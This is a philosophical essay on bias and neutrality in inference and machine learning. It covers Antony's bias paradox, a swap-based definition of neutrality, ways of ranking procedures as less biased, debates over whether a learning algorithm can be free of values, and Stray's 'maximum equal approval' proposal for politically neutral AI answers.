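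The regress also concerns how someone chooses or defends a procedure, not what the procedure does. A fair coin is still fair if a manager chooses it because he mistakenly believes it favours cake. So the argument shows only that nobody can prove a procedure neutral without assuming something, and leaves open whether the procedure is neutral.

### Antony's bias paradox

If all inquiry depends on bias, it seems inconsistent to call bias a fault. Antony (2022) describes how this problem arose in *The Importance of Being Partial*. From the 1980s, feminist scholars showed that men's dominance of fields such as history and biology had distorted the work done there. Many feminist philosophers also attacked the ideal of impartiality itself, arguing that everyone sees the world from some position. But if impartiality is a bad ideal, it is hard to say what was wrong with the men's partiality. Antony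 calls this the bias paradox. Heikes (2004) argues in *The bias paradox* that it isn't only a problem for feminists, since anyone who thinks that all views are biased and that some are still better faces it.

Antony answers that bias is not a fault in itself but does harm when it operates in the wrong circumstances. A magician may use a bent coin to delight an audience, but using one in a bet cheats anyone who believes the coin is fair. Young children master a language by about the age of four, although the speech they hear fits many different grammars. According to Noam Chomsky, this is possible because they are born with assumptions about what a grammar can be like. Antony calls the ideal of relying only on evidence "Dragnet objectivity", after a television detective who wanted just the facts. She argues that achieving it would leave us with less knowledge.

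The paradox depends on using "bias" in two senses. All inquiry needs assumptions that go beyond the evidence, but only some of those assumptions lead people astray. So Antony's argument gives us a reason not to want a learner without assumptions, but it gives no reason to think that such a learner is undefined or that we shouldn't want a judge who treats both sides alike.

We still need a way to tell good biases from bad ones. Some feminist theorists hold that people in unprivileged positions are likely to see things in a "less partial and less distorted" way. *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2012) points out that this comparison relies on a standard of impartiality, which the same theorists seem to undermine by holding that all scientific knowledge is socially situated. *Philosophy of Science Analytic Feminist Approaches* explains that feminist empiricists instead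 judge a bias by whether it helps or hinders the aims of science, such as finding significant truths.

This test works well when we can check the results. Someone who sees a dent in a drawing can run a finger over the page and feel that it is flat. A canteen's staff can likewise check which assumptions best predict which desserts the man will choose, but not which ones lead to the truth about his values. To choose assumptions for inferring his values, they need another test, such as how much harm would follow if an assumption were false.

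### Exactly neutral between stated alternatives

Someone who wants neutrality can avoid many of these problems by saying what the procedure should be neutral between. One exact definition uses a swap. A procedure is neutral between cake and fruit if swapping the two desserts everywhere in the record also swaps them in the answer:

answer(swapped record) = swapped answer(record).

The rule "people want whichever dessert they take more often" is exactly neutral between cake and fruit over five lunches, because swapping the desserts in the record always swaps the answer. If a man took cake four times and fruit once, the rule gives "cake", and if he took fruit four times and cake once, it gives "fruit". But if he took each equally often and the procedure breaks the tie alphabetically, it is no longer neutral, because it gives "cake" both before and after the swap.

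The same rule is far from neutral between the two explanations of the man's lunches. Swapping the explanations doesn't change the record, so it must not change a neutral answer either. Giving the two explanations even odds meets this requirement, while answering "He wants cake" does not. Neutrality between these explanations is therefore well defined and easy to achieve, but it doesn't settle what the man wants.

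An ideal can be useful even when nobody can reach it. No survey represents the staff perfectly, but a canteen that wants to know their tastes is usually right to aim for a more representative one. However, removing one bias doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the ideal. Suppose half of the staff want fruit, and a survey gives that figure because two errors cancel. People like to sound healthy, which adds 20 percentage points to fruit, and the canteen surveys people in the queue for cake, which subtracts 20. If the canteen then asks a representative group the same question, it removes the bias from the cake queue, but its estimate gets worse, rising to 70%.

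### "Less biased" without "unbiased"

One procedure can be less biased than another even if none is perfectly unbiased, just as seven is larger than five even though there is no largest number. But we have to choose how to compare them. Whether the corrected survey is less biased, for example, depends on whether we count its faults or measure its error.

Suppose that 80 of 100 diners want cake and 20 want fruit, and that we know who wants what. We can then compare three procedures on two measures. The first is the error in a procedure's estimate of how many diners want fruit. The second is the difference between its accuracy for diners who want cake and its accuracy for diners who want fruit.

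| What the procedure goes by | Right about people who want cake | Right about people who want fruit | Number it says want fruit | Error in the total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people take | 95% | 50% | 14 | 6 too few | 45 points |
| What people say | 75% | 90% | 38 | 18 too many | 15 points |
| What people order the day before | 95% | 85% | 21 | 1 too many | 10 points |

Going by what people take is less biased than going by what they say if bias is measured by the error in the total, but more biased if it is measured by the gap. The cook who has to buy the fruit will probably care about the total, whereas a weak-willed diner who wants fruit has more reason to care about the gap. They can still agree that going by what people order the day before is the least biased of the three methods, because it does best on both measures.

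We can therefore still call some procedures "less biased" than others, but we can't always rank two procedures this way. Each yardstick we add can remove a comparison on which people previously agreed. If we accepted every possible yardstick, we couldn't rank any procedures, because someone could always invent a yardstick that favours a particular one, such as "how often it agrees with what people take". Kelly requires the norm to be genuine, which presumably excludes such yardsticks, but people can disagree about which norms are genuine.

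### Can a learning algorithm be free of values?

Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could not build a value-free learning algorithm that works on real data and affects people.

Like Mitchell, she starts from the fact that learning needs assumptions beyond the data. Defenders of value-free science accept this but want to allow only epistemic standards. The usual list, from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, is accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

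Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson replies that nobody can separate epistemic standards from other standards without relying on social and political values. For example, choosing between novel theories and theories that agree with accepted ones can be partly political, even though agreement looks like a purely epistemic virtue. If the accepted theories ignore women, preferring theories that agree with them helps to keep women ignored, so someone who wants change has a reason to prefer novel ones.

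Johnson adds that a standard can take on the values of the society that uses it. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which the American regulator approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had ignored an average difference in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, research showed that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should have. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treated men as the standard case. But the researchers' simple assumption was false for a large share of the patients, and a concern for accuracy was reason enough to test it. The case is better evidence that a convenient assumption can harm people the researchers weren't thinking about.

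She also argues that any inference risks being wrong, so how sure we need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. An accuracy of 70% may be acceptable in a program that recognises people only to switch on office lights, but one that keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians should be close to perfect. One reply is that the program could report probabilities and leave decisions to its users. Richard Rudner anticipated this reply in 1953 and objected that whoever reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Some defenders of value-free science answer that being confident to some degree doesn't involve accepting anything.

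In the December 2025 version of his paper, Sterkenburg argues that Johnson moves too quickly from assumptions to values. As in his work with Grünwald, he separates the general learning rule from the assumptions that a designer feeds into it. Suppose a chemist sees that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form. If she believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form, she will expect all other samples of the salt to have the same form. Her assumption goes beyond the data, but she makes it because she thinks it is true. Sterkenburg doubts that we should call such an assumption a value. He also thinks that epistemic arguments support general rules, such as Bayesian updating, and that a designer can rely on these arguments in any political setting.

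He nevertheless accepts Johnson's conclusion because of how people build real systems. His example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues designed in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. They had an epistemic reason to build in some knowledge about images, for instance that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in others. But they trained the network to reduce its squared error instead of the number of digits it misread, because their training method needed a measure that changes smoothly. Nothing about digits required this choice, and practical matters such as convenience and computing time influenced other choices.

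Sterkenburg leaves open whether to group such practical reasons with moral and political values. He also admits that designers can't neatly separate the algorithm from earlier decisions about which problem to solve and what to count as an error. He does not examine the argument about risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest.

His point about the chemist is convincing, but it helps less with value inference. The chemist can check by looking at more samples of the salt. An observer who assumes that people usually take what they want has no similar check, because that assumption is normative. Even an engineer with unlimited computing time would need a normative assumption. So Johnson's conclusion holds for value inference even if her general argument fails. It doesn't follow that every assumption in the procedure is a value judgement. Once people have agreed on who wants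 fruit, how often those people say so is a question of fact.

### Political neutrality in AI

Designers of AI systems face these problems when people ask a chatbot about politics. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, reports an experiment from early 2024 by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which people talked about politics with several language models. Although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, people of all political orientations became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

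Stray does not treat the shift itself as evidence of bias, because good arguments may have caused it. He also rejects some simple definitions of neutrality. A model trained to have no effect on how people vote would resist good reasons for changing one's mind as well as bad ones, and might hide facts to do so. Requiring the model to be truthful isn't enough, since a careful selection of true facts can mislead. He thinks "objectivity" is not a coherent enough goal either, because somebody has to decide which facts matter, and he compares this problem to the no-free-lunch theorems.

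His own proposal, *maximum equal approval*, borrows from Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. For a controversial question, researchers show possible answers to people on each side and ask whether each answer fairly includes their view among others. The best answer has the highest level of approval that all sides can reach equally. Suppose 80% of one side and 15% of the other approve of a partisan answer, 20% of each side approve of an evasive one, and 45% of each side approve of one that sets out both cases. The model should give the answer that sets out both cases.

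This definition doesn't require an answer that everybody approves of. On very divisive topics, people tend to see even careful reporting as hostile to their side, and Stray thinks the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side. He illustrates this with three answers that a small language model gave about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. He expects the answer that gives arguments on both sides to do best, but he didn't survey anyone to find out.

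Fisher and co-authors similarly argue in a 2025 position paper that political neutrality in AI is impossible but that designers can approximate it. Designers then need a way to tell which of two systems is closer to neutral, and equal approval is one candidate. Equal approval measures fair treatment rather than truth, so both sides may approve of an answer that repeats a mistake they share. Stray says that the best answer will also tend to be accurate if the people in the debate care about accuracy, but sometimes they may not.

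Equal approval also depends on how we divide people into sides. Suppose 60% of the left and 60% of the right approve of answer X, and 50% of each approve of answer Y, so X is better. Now suppose the left has twice as many moderates as radicals, and 80% of the moderates but only 20% of the radicals approve of X. If half of each group approve of Y, then Y becomes the better answer when we count the radicals as a separate side, even though nobody has changed their mind about either answer.

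Stray would include positions that many people hold, or perhaps that matter to many people, and he notes that Wikipedia's editors already have to decide which views to exclude as fringe. He is unsure whether an answer about the shape of the Earth should seem fair to people who believe it is flat. The model can say that the Earth is round unless these believers count as a side, in which case it has to present their case well enough to win their approval.
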